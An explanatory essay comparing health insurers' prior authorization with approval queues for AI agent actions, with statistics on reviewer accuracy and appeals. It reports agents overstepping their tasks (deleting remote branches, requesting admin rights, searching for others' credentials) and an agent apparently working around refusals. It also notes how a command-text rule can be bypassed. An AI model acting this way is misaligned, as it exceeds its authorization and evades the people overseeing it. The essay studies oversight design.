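# What approval queues for AI agent actions can learn from medical prior authorization

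## How the two approval systems work

An approval gate is a rule that holds an action until someone permits it. American health insurers run a very large one called prior authorization. The insurer must approve certain treatments, drugs or services before a clinician provides them, or it will not pay. A newer gate applies to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, sending messages or spending money. Many agents stop before some of those actions and wait for a person to approve or reject them.

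Both systems rely on someone reviewing a proposed action while it can still be stopped. But requests arrive all day and most of them are fine, so the reviewer may eventually start answering without reading them, even though the rules haven't changed. Insurers have dealt with this problem for much longer than software developers have, and federal rules require many of them to publish figures on their decisions. How much of their experience applies to agents depends a good deal on how each system works.

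### From the doctor's order to the outside review

Insurers introduced prior authorization as a narrow way to contain costs and later extended it, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *As prior authorization requirements expand, consumers need help fighting denials* (2026). However, *Examining Prior Authorization in Health Insurance* (Pestaina and Pollitz, 2022) explains that the official test is whether the care is medically necessary and otherwise covered, and that insurers often write the standards for that judgement themselves.

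People inside the industry give a wider range of reasons. Thomas, Daus and colleagues (2025) interviewed 44 leaders of insurance plans, home health agencies and the companies that manage home health care for insurers for *Prior authorization and utilization management for post-acute home health in Medicare Advantage*. Some cited reducing costs, while others cited guarding against "bad actors" among providers. A leader at one plan described its reviews as a friendly check that everyone agreed on the patient's care. Another executive called authorization a crude way of managing how much care people use and said he tried to avoid it.

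Many of the best numbers on prior authorization come from Medicare Advantage, the privately run plans that provide the benefits of Medicare, the federal insurance for older and disabled Americans. These plans made 52.8 million prior authorization decisions in 2024, or about 1.7 per enrollee, according to the health policy research group KFF (*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, 2026). Nearly every enrollee needs approval for some services, most often expensive ones such as hospital stays and chemotherapy. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, requires approval only for some outpatient procedures, non-emergency ambulance rides, and equipment such as powered wheelchairs.

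Suppose an 82-year-old woman has had successful surgery for a broken hip, and her hospital physician wants to send her to a skilled nursing facility for some weeks of therapy before she goes home. If she has a Medicare Advantage plan, the stay almost certainly needs the insurer's approval. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* finds that 95% of enrollees in 2026 are in a plan that requires it. These stays are expensive enough to explain the insurers' interest, since traditional Medicare paid an average of $16,000 for each one in 2023.

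After a physician orders care, someone at the hospital has to find out whether the patient's health plan requires approval and, if it does, collect the medical records that support the request. Kaiser Permanente's *Prior authorization reviews*, an insurer's instructions to clinicians, points them to an online tool that shows whether a given billing code requires approval. It also warns that a request may be denied solely because it lacks supporting documents.

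The insurer's criteria often reach the requester as a questionnaire. A guide from Neighborhood Health Plan of Rhode Island (2024) describes this process for InterQual, a commercial set of criteria. The user answers on-screen questions, each with explanatory notes, until no selections remain, and can then open a summary of the result. The questionnaire turns a clinical judgement about one patient into a series of selected answers with records attached.

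Software may make the first decision. Magellan Healthcare reviews requests for insurers. In its flow chart, *MHC Standard Prior Auth Flow* (2019), the requester answers an algorithm's questions, and the algorithm may approve the request immediately. Otherwise, an initial reviewer gathers any missing records and approves the request if it meets the criteria. Salesforce's *Authorization Request Process Flow in a Payer’s Office*, written for insurers that use the company's software, divides the human work further. An intake specialist enters the request, an administrative reviewer checks that the patient is eligible and the paperwork is complete, and a nurse compares the case with the guidelines. The nurse can approve the request or refer it to the medical director.

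At this stage, the same order from the same physician can get very different scrutiny depending on the patient's insurance plan. Thomas and colleagues heard of plans that approve home health care automatically after a hospital stay, plans that do a light review, and plans that require full documentation before deciding.

A federal rule, reproduced in FindLaw's *Organization determinations*, requires a Medicare Advantage plan to have a physician or another licensed professional with suitable expertise review a request before refusing it, in whole or in part, as medically unnecessary. Approvals don't need this review, so software or a nurse may approve the hip patient's request without any doctor at the insurer seeing it.

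Before refusing a request, an insurer may hold a phone call known as a peer-to-peer review. The American Medical Association's *7 prior authorization terms that drive every doctor to distraction* defines this as a discussion between the ordering physician and a physician who works for the insurer. On Magellan Healthcare's chart, the company's doctor attempts the call when the request does not look approvable. The ordering physician can then supply more clinical information, choose a different procedure or cancel the request. A cancelled request is not a denial, and KFF leaves withdrawn requests out of the totals in its statistics.

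The insurer then approves the request, denies it, or approves part of it, say 10 of 14 therapy sessions. Since January 2026, Medicare Advantage plans have had seven calendar days to answer a standard request, down from fourteen. They have 72 hours for an urgent request, where the ordinary wait could endanger the patient's life, health or recovery. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives a median response time of only about one day for standard requests in 2025. When Kaiser Permanente denies a request, it sends the patient and the clinician a letter with the reasons, the criteria it applied, instructions for an appeal and a way for the clinician to reach the reviewer.

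Few patients appeal a denial. Those who do first go back to the same insurer, which reconsiders its own decision. If a Medicare Advantage plan stands by the denial, it must send the file to an outside reviewer, even if the patient doesn't ask. The reviewer is a private contractor. According to C2C Innovative Solutions' *Medicare Appeals and Your Rights*, it normally has 72 hours for a fast review and 30 to 44 days for care the patient is still waiting for. The patient can then appeal to an administrative law judge, a federal appeals council and finally a federal court. The *Managed Care Appeals Flow Chart* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, lists a minimum amount in dispute for the judge and the court.

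The final check on denials is weaker outside Medicare Advantage. According to KFF, Medicaid managed care plans, which cover people with low incomes, and individual plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces don't automatically send upheld denials to an outside medical reviewer. Some states have created their own external review processes. Pennsylvania opened one in 2024, and its use tripled within a year, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

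### From the agent's command to the permission prompt

Programmers keep a project's code in a repository, a store of files that records every saved change. They work on separate lines of change within it, called branches, and leave many behind when the work is over. Some branches exist only on a programmer's own machine, and others, called remote branches, are on a server the whole team uses.

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by the AI company Anthropic, describes a case from the company's incident log in which a user asked its coding agent, Claude Code, to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the remote branches, worked out a pattern that matched the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only local branches.

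An approval gate can work here because the language model only writes commands, and the program around it decides whether to run them. Anthropic says in its documentation that this program enforces the permission rules regardless of the model's instructions. A command that lists the branches changes nothing, so Claude Code treats it as read-only and normally runs it without asking for approval.

For the deletion, though, Claude Code compares the command with rules that the user or their organization has written. It checks the rules that deny first, then those that require it to ask the user, then those that allow. The first match decides, so a broad prohibition overrides a narrower permission. In git, the standard program for managing repositories, deleting a remote branch is a form of the "push" command, so a rule against commands that begin with "git push" would block it. But the rule matches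 text, so the same command with an extra option between "git" and "push" would get past it.

If no rule allows or blocks the command and the session is in what Anthropic calls Manual mode, the program shows the user a permission prompt with the exact command and a short description of its purpose. The user can approve the command once, approve it and create a standing rule that allows similar commands without asking, or refuse it. If the user refuses with a comment, the agent receives the comment as the reason and continues the task. If the user refuses without a comment in the main conversation, the agent stops and waits.

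Claude Code sessions usually started in manual mode in the past. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, interactive sessions in current versions start in auto mode by default, and a second AI model reviews most of the actions that would otherwise have prompted the user. Some actions still go to the user, including any command that matches a rule that requires asking the user.

Whether Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, needs approval for an action depends mainly on where the action takes place. Codex works inside a sandbox, an area of the computer with restricted access to files and the network, and under the common "on-request" policy it asks only when it needs to go outside. Requests go to the user by default, though OpenAI also offers an agent that can review them instead. Most actions stay inside the sandbox and so need no approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human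 oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the proportions at OpenAI with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted a person.

The person who answers an approval request doesn't have to be the one who gave the agent its task. An organization can require approval for a particular tool. According to Anthropic, its developer kit then passes the request to a function in the organization's application, and the developers decide what that function does. It might show an ordinary prompt, or file a ticket in a shared approval queue, where a colleague who knows nothing about the conversation picks it up an hour later. In the branch deletion example, that colleague would want to know what the user had asked for, which the command doesn't show.

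The agent gate has quickly become common. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent products in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* and found that, as of April 2026, 15 asked for approval while the agent was running. They also note that a single job, such as reorganizing a program's login code, can set off dozens of prompts.

### One action, a whole plan, or the finished work

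Prompting the user to approve each command is the most literal form of approval, but it is awkward for tidying a repository. If the agent deletes fourteen branches one at a time, the user gets fourteen small prompts and never sees the full list. If it deletes them all in one command, all fourteen deletions depend on the user's answer to a single prompt.

Approving a whole plan addresses this by having the user decide earlier. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the repository and writes a proposal, and it normally cannot edit the code until the user accepts. In the branch example, the proposal might list the fourteen branches to delete and the three to keep, and a user who meant only local branches would have a fair chance of noticing the word "remote". When accepting, the user chooses whether to check each edit as well or let the agent proceed in auto mode. Choosing auto mode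 means relying heavily on the plan, because the agent has not yet written the commands it describes. Even when a user approves a single action, the agent can do something the user didn't expect, as happened to a developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026).

Review after the fact lets the agent act first. Claude Code has a mode for this too, in which the agent edits files freely within the working folder and the user reads through the changes later. This is not strictly a gate, because no action waits for approval. It works well for code edits when the repository has saved the earlier version, since the user can restore it. It is a poor fit for deleting remote branches, because by the time anyone reads the log, a colleague may have lost work that exists nowhere else. Companies also use this kind of review. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how,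 after a security alert about the agent, an AI system reviews the original request, the agent's actions and the approval decisions, and passes its analysis to the security team.

In practice people mix these approaches. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of software practitioners said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent while it works, and 52.3% said they check the result once it has finished. Insurers face the same choice of timing. One plan executive told Thomas and colleagues that insurers should require only notice for a certain number of home visits and authorize them afterwards.

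### Requesters, reviewers and their errors

In both systems, a requester proposes an action and a reviewer decides whether to allow it. In medical prior authorization, the requester is a clinician and the reviewer is the insurer's software, nurse or doctor. In an approval queue for agent actions, the requester is the agent and the reviewer is a user, a colleague or a program.

The base rate is the share of all requests that the reviewer should refuse. For an insurer, the requests to refuse are those for care that the patient does not need or the policy does not cover. For an agent, they include mistakes, actions induced by hostile instructions hidden in a web page or file, and overreach, meaning actions that go beyond what the user's task authorized, as the branch deletion probably did.

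Two numbers measure how well the reviewer does. The catch rate is the share of bad requests that the reviewer refuses, and the false refusal rate is the share of acceptable requests that the reviewer refuses. Anthropic's engineers call the false refusal rate the false positive rate. Their false negative rate is the share of bad requests that the reviewer approves, so a false negative rate of 20% means a catch rate of 80%. A reviewer who becomes more suspicious without becoming better informed will refuse more bad requests but also more acceptable ones.

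The share of refusals that are right depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of requests that are bad. If 10 of 1,000 requests are bad, a hypothetical reviewer who catches 80% of bad requests and wrongly refuses 2% of good ones will refuse 8 bad requests and about 20 good ones. Only 8 of those 28 refusals are right, so a requester could fairly complain that the reviewer mostly blocks legitimate work. If 200 of the 1,000 requests are bad, the same reviewer will refuse 160 bad requests and 16 good ones, so about nine in ten refusals are right. But 40 bad requests will get through, compared with 2 in the first case.

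## Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

The case for learning about agent approvals from prior authorization is an argument by analogy. It has three premises:

1. Both gates put scarce reviewers in front of a large stream of requests, most of which are acceptable.
2. Both kinds of reviewer depend on what the requester tells them.
3. Both gates impose delay.

If these premises are true, both systems should fail in similar ways. For example, we would expect reviewers to stop reading requests and requesters to look for ways around review. The premises mostly hold, but they leave out what the reviewer stands to gain, which strongly affects the kind of mistake that is likely.

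### A large stream of mostly acceptable requests

Both kinds of reviewer approve most requests. Medicare Advantage plans approved more than 92% of prior authorization requests in full in 2024, according to KFF. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

The premise, though, is about how many requests should be approved, which is harder to know. A user who approved everything without looking would have an approval rate of 100% even if half the commands were dangerous. Anthropic thinks most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but it also takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve by reflex, and both could be true. Insurers also refused some acceptable requests. APTA (2022), an association of physical therapists, reported that experts who examined a sample of prior authorization denials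 for the inspector general of the US health department judged 13% to be mistakes.

Approval rates also depend on how many requests require approval. In KFF's data for 2024, plans run by the insurer Elevance handled 3.0 requests per enrollee and denied 4.2% of them, while UnitedHealth's plans handled 1.0 and denied 12.8%. Both companies therefore denied about 13 requests per 100 enrollees. UnitedHealth's denial rate was three times as high, but this may be just because Elevance asks clinicians to submit many more requests that it nearly always approves. Traditional Medicare fits this pattern, having denied 22.9% of requests from a short list of services, some of which it chose because people often used them unnecessarily or for cosmetic reasons.

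The premise that reviewers approve almost every request is about right for gates that cover a lot of routine activity, which includes most permission prompts. It is much shakier for narrow gates around expensive or unusual things. Medicare Advantage insurers deny 54% of requests for stays in inpatient rehabilitation facilities and 65% for long-term care hospitals, according to KFF. The pattern is similar for agents. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests.

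Reviewers are scarce in both systems, but insurers can add more. Plan leaders told Thomas and colleagues that they had hired staff, created departments for the work or contracted it out. A user who approves an agent's actions can't expand their own attention this way. Anthropic estimates that prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, writes that reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or several run at once.

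### What the requester tells the reviewer

An insurer's nurse normally works only from the hospital's records, and KFF lists missing documents as one possible reason insurers reverse so many denials on appeal.

A user looking at a permission prompt has a similar problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and in 31 of them an uninformative prompt played a part. The prompts showed commands but not their effects on the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in the script. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 62.6% of practitioners expressed doubt about whether agents were doing what they claimed.

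However, the user knows what they intended, and the agent can only guess. The person who typed "clean up old branches" knows whether they meant the remote ones. The insurer's reviewer has no such advantage over the hospital physician, who has examined the patient with the broken hip when the reviewer has not. So a user depends on the agent to learn what a command will do, but can judge for themselves whether they wanted it done.

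An automated reviewer can rely even less on the requester. In Claude Code's auto mode, the reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because a persuasive one might lead the reviewer to approve something it shouldn't. An insurer could hardly remove a clinician's notes, because almost nothing would be left to review.

### A day and eight seconds

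An insurer's median prior authorization decision takes about a day, around 10,000 times as long as people in one study took to answer each approval prompt from an agent. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, including messages, purchases and deletions. The group that had to answer a prompt for every action spent about 142 seconds in total, or roughly 8 seconds per prompt.

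These numbers don't measure quite the same thing. The insurers' times start when the hospital submits the request, so they leave out the time spent collecting records. A median also doesn't show how long the longest waits are. One home health leader told Thomas and colleagues that authorization can keep patients in some hospitals for several extra days. Yan's participants were sitting at the screen, but if an agent asks for approval while its user is at lunch, the wait could easily be an hour.

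What can happen during the wait matters more for the comparison. In a day, a nurse can ask for a missing record, or two doctors can talk on the phone. In eight seconds, a user at a prompt can read a sentence or two. That leaves no time to get advice, and often nobody is available to give it. We can therefore learn little about that user from findings on how insurers use clinical expertise.

### Who gains from a refusal

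Medicare Advantage plans receive a fixed payment for each member, so they can keep money they don't spend on care. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* calls this a potential incentive to deny services to increase profits.

Some of the office's later findings are consistent with plans responding to that incentive. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers requests for skilled nursing facilities, like the hip patient's. Plans reversed 95% of the denials that people appealed, according to the American Medical Association's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*. The association, which lobbies for physicians, also cites the finding that CVS Health, a large insurer, denied 80% of requests for long-term acute care hospitals.

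The industry disputes this picture. In MedCity News (2026), the Better Medicare Alliance, which advocates for Medicare Advantage, objects that the data are from 2024 and that insurers have since dropped about 6.5 million authorizations across their markets. AHIP, the insurers' association, says the reports don't account for wide variation in the cost and quality of care after a hospital stay. That is a reasonable point about denial rates, because even a careful reviewer would refuse many requests if many of the requested stays were poor value. But it doesn't explain why plans reversed nearly all the skilled nursing denials that patients or their clinicians contested.

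Profit can't fully explain denials. Traditional Medicare makes no profit, yet it denied a larger share of requests than Medicare Advantage plans did, although it requires prior authorization for far fewer services. Most plans also approve most requests. Still, insurers seem to have a standing reason to refuse, which probably matters most when the care is expensive and the criteria leave room for judgement.

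An agent's user is in nearly the opposite position. They started the agent to get something done, and each refusal delays it. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster. Another said that with three hours left before a deadline, they would not read anything.

Careless or overworked insurers tend to refuse requests they should approve, while users in the same state tend to approve requests they should refuse. The insurers' error shows up as a high false refusal rate and the users' as a low catch rate. Anthropic saw the users' error in a test with 1,053 paid testers, most of whom approved a dangerous command that had replaced an ordinary prompt.

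These are only tendencies. Insurers can also approve by habit: a home health leader described some of them as "rubber stamping" whatever care plan the agency wrote. The people in Yan's study who answered every prompt refused about 60% of the overreaching requests, though they had fairly favourable conditions: a short session, requests in plain language, and no work of their own waiting on the answer.

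### Who bears the mistake, and what happens next

APTA describes a case from the inspector general's 2022 report in which a plan refused to transfer a hospital patient to a skilled nursing facility. The patient was recovering from a skin infection and pressure ulcers and could not walk. The plan later reversed its decision, but the patient bore most of the harm from the mistake.

A wrong refusal usually harms an agent's user much less than it harms a patient. Anthropic says that when its automated reviewer blocks a harmless action, the agent only has to retry once and usually finds another way to finish the task. Wrong approvals are the bigger worry, and they can harm people other than the user. In a case from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computing cluster and tried to delete the job with the closest name, which could have belonged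 to someone else.

It is also less clear what counts as a mistake when people review work done on their own behalf. In Yan's simulated day, the agent proposed buying a $25 airport lounge pass that the task had not called for, and 11 of the 34 people who had to answer every prompt allowed it. Yan counts the purchase as overreach, but some of those 11 may have wanted the pass. A user can authorize a new action by approving it, whereas an insurer's doctor can't make a treatment medically necessary by approving it. So error rates for users depend partly on how a mistake is defined, in a way that error rates for insurers do not. This matters less for actions that hardly any user would want, such as deleting a database.

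The two systems also differ in what happens after a refusal. In prior authorization, clinicians and patients can appeal, which makes someone review the same request again. They appealed only 11.5% of Medicare Advantage denials in 2024, but plans fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those appealed.

An agent normally responds to a refusal by trying something else. When the automated reviewer in Claude Code refuses an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the program brings in the user. It can be hard to tell whether the new approach complies with the refusal. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues had refused several of Codex's requests while debugging. Eventually the agent stopped asking and kept working, and the developer concluded that it had found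 a way around the refusals.

Clinicians and agents can both change course after a refusal. A clinician might order a different procedure, but this takes days and often involves sending the insurer a new request. An agent can switch in seconds, perhaps to an action that doesn't need approval. The overturn rate therefore has no natural equivalent for agents, because an agent usually replaces the refused command with a different one.

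### When the reviewer is an operations team

Much of the contrast so far depends on the user being the reviewer, but companies can choose a different reviewer. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the user, whose request starts the work, from the operator, the organization that sets the agent's policies, supplies its credentials and takes responsibility for running it. A user may want something that the operator forbids.

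Suppose a finance analyst asks an agent to set up read-only access to the company's cloud bills, and the agent requests a role with full administrative control of the account. Anthropic describes an agent making this mistake internally, where an automated reviewer caught it. In our example, the request goes into an approval queue for the operations team at the analyst's company.

The team is much like an insurer in some respects. It is a separate party and learns what the analyst wanted only from the ticket. If the ticket contains only "billing access", an engineer may not realize that read-only access would have been enough. If the team wrongly refuses or takes two days to answer, the analyst is the one who waits. But the engineer probably knows far better than the analyst what an administrative role allows, so the team is better than the analyst at judging the action's effects, though worse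 at judging its purpose.

The effect of the incentives is harder to predict. The team gets little benefit from the analyst's finished report and may get the blame for a security breach, which should push it towards refusing. But it doesn't keep the money saved by a refusal, whereas an insurer can. It also works for the same company as the analyst, whose manager may complain about slow tickets. A team that is judged on how quickly it clears the queue could easily start approving everything. Whether the team tends to refuse too much or approve too much therefore depends on what the company holds it responsible for. Neither Anthropic's test nor Yan's experiment can settle this, because the people answering the prompts in both were running the session themselves.

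After a refusal, the analyst can contest the decision by explaining what the access is for, much as a physician does on the phone with an insurer's doctor. Meanwhile, the agent may look for another route. It might request the read-only role, which would be the right result, or it might search the system for someone else's credentials, as an agent in Anthropic's incident log did after an access error. The operations team would see the role request in its queue but might never see the credential search.

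The operations team is thus closer to the insurer on information, delay and separation between the parties, but not reliably on incentives. The table shows how far each kind of finding from prior authorization can apply to approval queues for AI agents.

| Kind of finding | A user answering prompts | An operations team with a queue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How attention holds up over many requests | Carries over, but the habitual answer is more likely to be yes | Carries over, but the habitual answer could be yes or no |
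| What happens when requests lack information | Carries over for an action's effects, not for what the user wanted | Carries over, especially for what the user wanted |
| What delay does to the work | Some kinds of cost carry over, but not their size | Carries over better, because requests wait in a queue |
| How often reviewers refuse and appeals succeed | Does not carry over | The rates don't, but the measures could if people can contest refusals |
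| How money affects decisions | Does not carry over directly | Carries over only if the team gains or loses by its answers |

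## How to tell a review from a ritual

An approval gate does its job if the reviewer refuses bad requests more often than good ones. The simplest measure of this is the catch rate minus the false refusal rate. A reviewer who refuses 80% of bad requests and 2% of good ones scores 78 out of 100.

We can score a reviewer by taking the percentage of bad requests they refuse and subtracting the percentage of good requests they refuse. Statisticians call this measure Youden's index and use it to assess medical tests. A reviewer who tosses a coin will refuse about half of each and score about zero. So will anyone else whose answers are unrelated to the quality of the request, including someone who approves everything (0 minus 0) or refuses everything (100 minus 100). We can call a review real to the extent that its score is above zero, and a ritual if the score is close to zero.

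Under this definition, the reviewer's effort doesn't matter. An engineer could study a ticket for ten minutes and still do no better than chance because the ticket leaves out what the user asked for. Careful review can therefore be a ritual, as rubber-stamping can.

The score gives a percentage point of missed bad requests the same weight as a percentage point of wrongly refused good ones, although a missed bad request might delete a database and a wrong refusal might only cause a moment's annoyance. It also leaves out the good a gate does by deterring bad requests, as when clinicians stop ordering an unnecessary treatment because they know the insurer will refuse it.

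Reviewers can err by approving unsafe actions or by refusing harmless ones, and it is easy to count only the error we worry about more. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) reports an experiment that counted both on approval screens for AI agents. People who saw a summary of an action's consequences made fewer unsafe approvals than people who saw only a log of the evidence, though the size of the difference was very uncertain. They also approved slightly fewer harmless requests. The paper warns that an approval screen has not succeeded if it prevents unsafe approvals by getting people to refuse everything.

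### Two reviewers with the same approval rate

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous. Two reviewers each approve 97% of the requests. One refuses 30 at random, while the other's 30 refusals include 9 of the 10 dangerous requests.

| | Random reviewer | Discerning reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests approved | 970 | 970 |
| Dangerous requests refused | 0.3 on average | 9 |
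| Harmless requests refused | 29.7 on average | 21 |
| Catch rate | 3% | 90% |
| False refusal rate | 3% | 2.1% |
| Score | 0 | 88 |

The random reviewer lets through nearly all of the dangerous actions and the discerning reviewer lets through only one, but a manager who looked only at approval rates could not tell the two reviewers apart. A reviewer who approves 97% of these requests could score anywhere from about −3, if all 30 refusals were of harmless requests, to 98, if they included all 10 dangerous ones.

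This happens because dangerous requests are so few. The share of requests that a reviewer refuses is:

(base rate × catch rate) + ((1 − base rate) × false refusal rate)

If 1% of requests are bad, refusals of bad requests can never exceed 1% of all requests. Raising the catch rate from 3% to 90% would change the share refused by less than a percentage point, and a slightly different mix of requests could easily hide that. So an approval rate mostly reflects how the reviewer treats good requests. Anthropic's 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts is compatible with very good review and with no review at all.

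An approval rate can sometimes show that review is bad, though. If the reviewer in the example approved 998 of the 1,000 requests, they could have caught at most 2 of the 10 dangerous ones. A very high approval rate therefore limits the share of dangerous requests a reviewer could have caught, provided we know roughly how many there were. A low approval rate doesn't guarantee a good catch rate, because the reviewer may be refusing the wrong requests.

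The number of requests sent for review is no better as a guide. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a program that sends a person five agent actions a day with one that sends five hundred. According to the paper, the second program's routine requests use up attention that the dangerous one needs, even though most people would call that program safer. The results come from modelling and not from observing reviewers, so they don't establish how large this effect is, but they do show why a long log of completed approvals shouldn't reassure anyone by itself.

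### What appeals reveal

Appeals offer some evidence about insurers' denials. According to KFF, Medicare Advantage plans fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7% of the total. Patients and clinicians appealed only 11.5% of those denials, but the plans fully or partly overturned 80.7% of those appealed.

The 80.7% reversal rate covers only the 11.5% of denials that were appealed, so plans reversed about 9% of all denials, or roughly 380,000, and upheld another 2%. Nobody appealed the remaining 88.5%, and the appeal figures don't show whether those denials were right. The share of all denials that were wrong is at most 9% if every uncontested denial was right, but could be as high as about 98% if they were all wrong.

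To narrow this range, we would need to know how people who appeal differ from those who don't. If people mostly appeal when they have a strong case, the uncontested denials are probably better justified than the contested ones. But many patients may give up for reasons unrelated to the strength of their case. Health policy researcher Miranda Yaver told Connole (2026), in *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency*, that older people with cognitive decline may find it especially hard to appeal. Appeal rates also varied widely between insurers in KFF's data, from 1.6% of denials at Kaiser Permanente to 19.9% at CVS Health, so the strength of the case is probably not the only factor.

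In June 2026, the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) published much more specific figures on care after a hospital stay. They cover requests made in June 2024 to 19 insurers, which have 86% of Medicare Advantage enrollees, according to LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*. HHS OIG found that plans denied 12% of requests for skilled nursing facilities, where the patient with the broken hip was going. Plans overturned 95% of the nursing facility denials that were appealed, but far fewer for two more expensive kinds of care, according to its companion report, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*.

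| Type of request, 2024 | Denials appealed | Appealed denials overturned | All denials reversed on appeal | Highest possible share of wrong denials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All services | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% | 98% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 18% | 95% | 17% | 99% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 31% | 43% | 13% | 82% |
| Long-term care hospital | 36% | 36% | 13% | 77% |

The last two columns follow from the other figures if we assume that plans were right about every denial they upheld. The three kinds of care differ less in these columns than in their overturn rates. Plans overturned appealed denials more than twice as often for nursing facilities as for long-term care hospitals, but they reversed 17% of all denials for nursing facilities and 13% for long-term care hospitals. The overturn rate also falls as the appeal rate rises, as we'd expect if people contest their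 strongest cases first. Three kinds of care are too few to establish this, and plans might instead review nursing facility requests less well.

Denial rates for nursing facility care ranged from 0.4% at one insurer to 23% at another. Differences in patients or hospitals could explain some of this gap, but approval probably also depends a good deal on which insurer reviews the request. The rates don't show which insurer reviews well. If 5% of requests to the most lenient insurer were for care the patient didn't need, its 0.4% denial rate means it caught at most 8% of them. The insurer that denied 23% might have caught nearly all of its requests for unneeded care, or it might have denied many good requests.

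Contractors are also part of the explanation. naviHealth, which UnitedHealth owns, handled half of the nursing facility requests. It denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that reviewed requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers overturned 97% of the naviHealth denials that people appealed. HHS OIG questions whether insurers train and supervise their contractors properly.

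### Does an overturned denial mean a mistake?

The insurers' association AHIP objects that the inspector general's reports give no reasons for the denials. A plan may deny a request because a document is missing, then approve it on appeal once the clinician's office sends the document. On this view, a high overturn rate shows that hospitals submit incomplete requests, and the insurer's reviewers did nothing wrong.

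I think this objection is partly right, but it confuses the reviewer's performance with the gate's. A nurse who denies a request because the file contains no evidence of medical need may be making the best decision available. But if the patient needed the care, the gate has still refused an acceptable request. It may be fair to blame the hospital for the missing document, and that may suggest a different remedy, but the refusal is still wrong from the patient's point of view.

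A document reported as missing may also have been in the file all along, or may not have mattered. In its 2022 study of denials, HHS OIG describes a plan that denied Botox treatment for incontinence and asked for records of the patient's earlier use of the drug, which it already had. Another plan denied a CT scan to a patient with endometrial cancer, then reversed itself five weeks later after the clinician appealed and sent more information. An insurer could list that as a paperwork problem, but the physicians who re-examined the case found that the original request had contained enough evidence. HHS OIG's sample was too small to estimate how often each cause occurs.

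Another reason to be careful with overturn rates is that they depend partly on what happens to the insurer after an appeal. KFF notes that losing at the automatic outside review can lower a Medicare Advantage plan's star rating, the government's public measure of its quality, so a plan might reverse a denial it still thinks is right. In 2025, insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, but fewer in markets without this automatic step: 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces. The inspector general's office has suggested that the prospect of outside review leads Medicare Advantage plans to look harder at appeals.

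Yaver proposes requiring insurers to give a reason whenever they reverse a denial. We could then separate reversals caused by a billing code error or a change in the patient's condition from those where the first reviewer had all the information needed and got it wrong.

Even perfect information about appeals would cover wrongful denials but miss wrongful approvals, because nobody appeals an approval. A health plan that approved every unnecessary treatment would have an excellent appeals record even though its catch rate was zero.

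### Comparing 2024 with 2025

Insurers had to publish their first figures under newer federal rules, for 2025, by the end of March 2026. In KFF's analysis of these figures, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard requests and overturned 67% of appealed denials. The 2024 figures, 7.7% and 80.7%, don't measure the same thing, so the differences don't establish that insurers became much stricter or that appeals became less successful.

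The 2024 figures come from request counts that all Medicare Advantage insurers report to the government. The 2025 figures come from percentages that six large insurers, with 69% of enrollees, posted on their websites. The 12% excludes urgent requests, 10% of which the insurers denied. The appeals figures may also count different things, because the government now tells insurers in its guidance to combine their own reconsiderations with outside reviews, while the 2024 figure covers only the insurers' reconsiderations.

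KFF also had to combine the insurers' percentages without knowing how many requests each one was based on, so it weighted them by enrollment, which can change the result considerably. Suppose two insurers have a million enrollees each. One receives 1.0 requests per enrollee and denies 12.8%, as UnitedHealth did in 2024, and the other receives 3.0 and denies 4.2%, as Elevance did. Together they deny 254,000 of 4 million requests, or 6.4%, but weighting their denial rates by enrollment gives 8.5%. Insurers with fewer requests per enrollee usually deny a larger share, so weighting by enrollment tends to raise the average.

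Insurers may have become stricter in 2025 as well. UnitedHealth denied 17% of standard requests that year, compared with 12.8% of all requests in 2024. But it denied standard requests somewhat more often than urgent ones, so even these figures aren't directly comparable.

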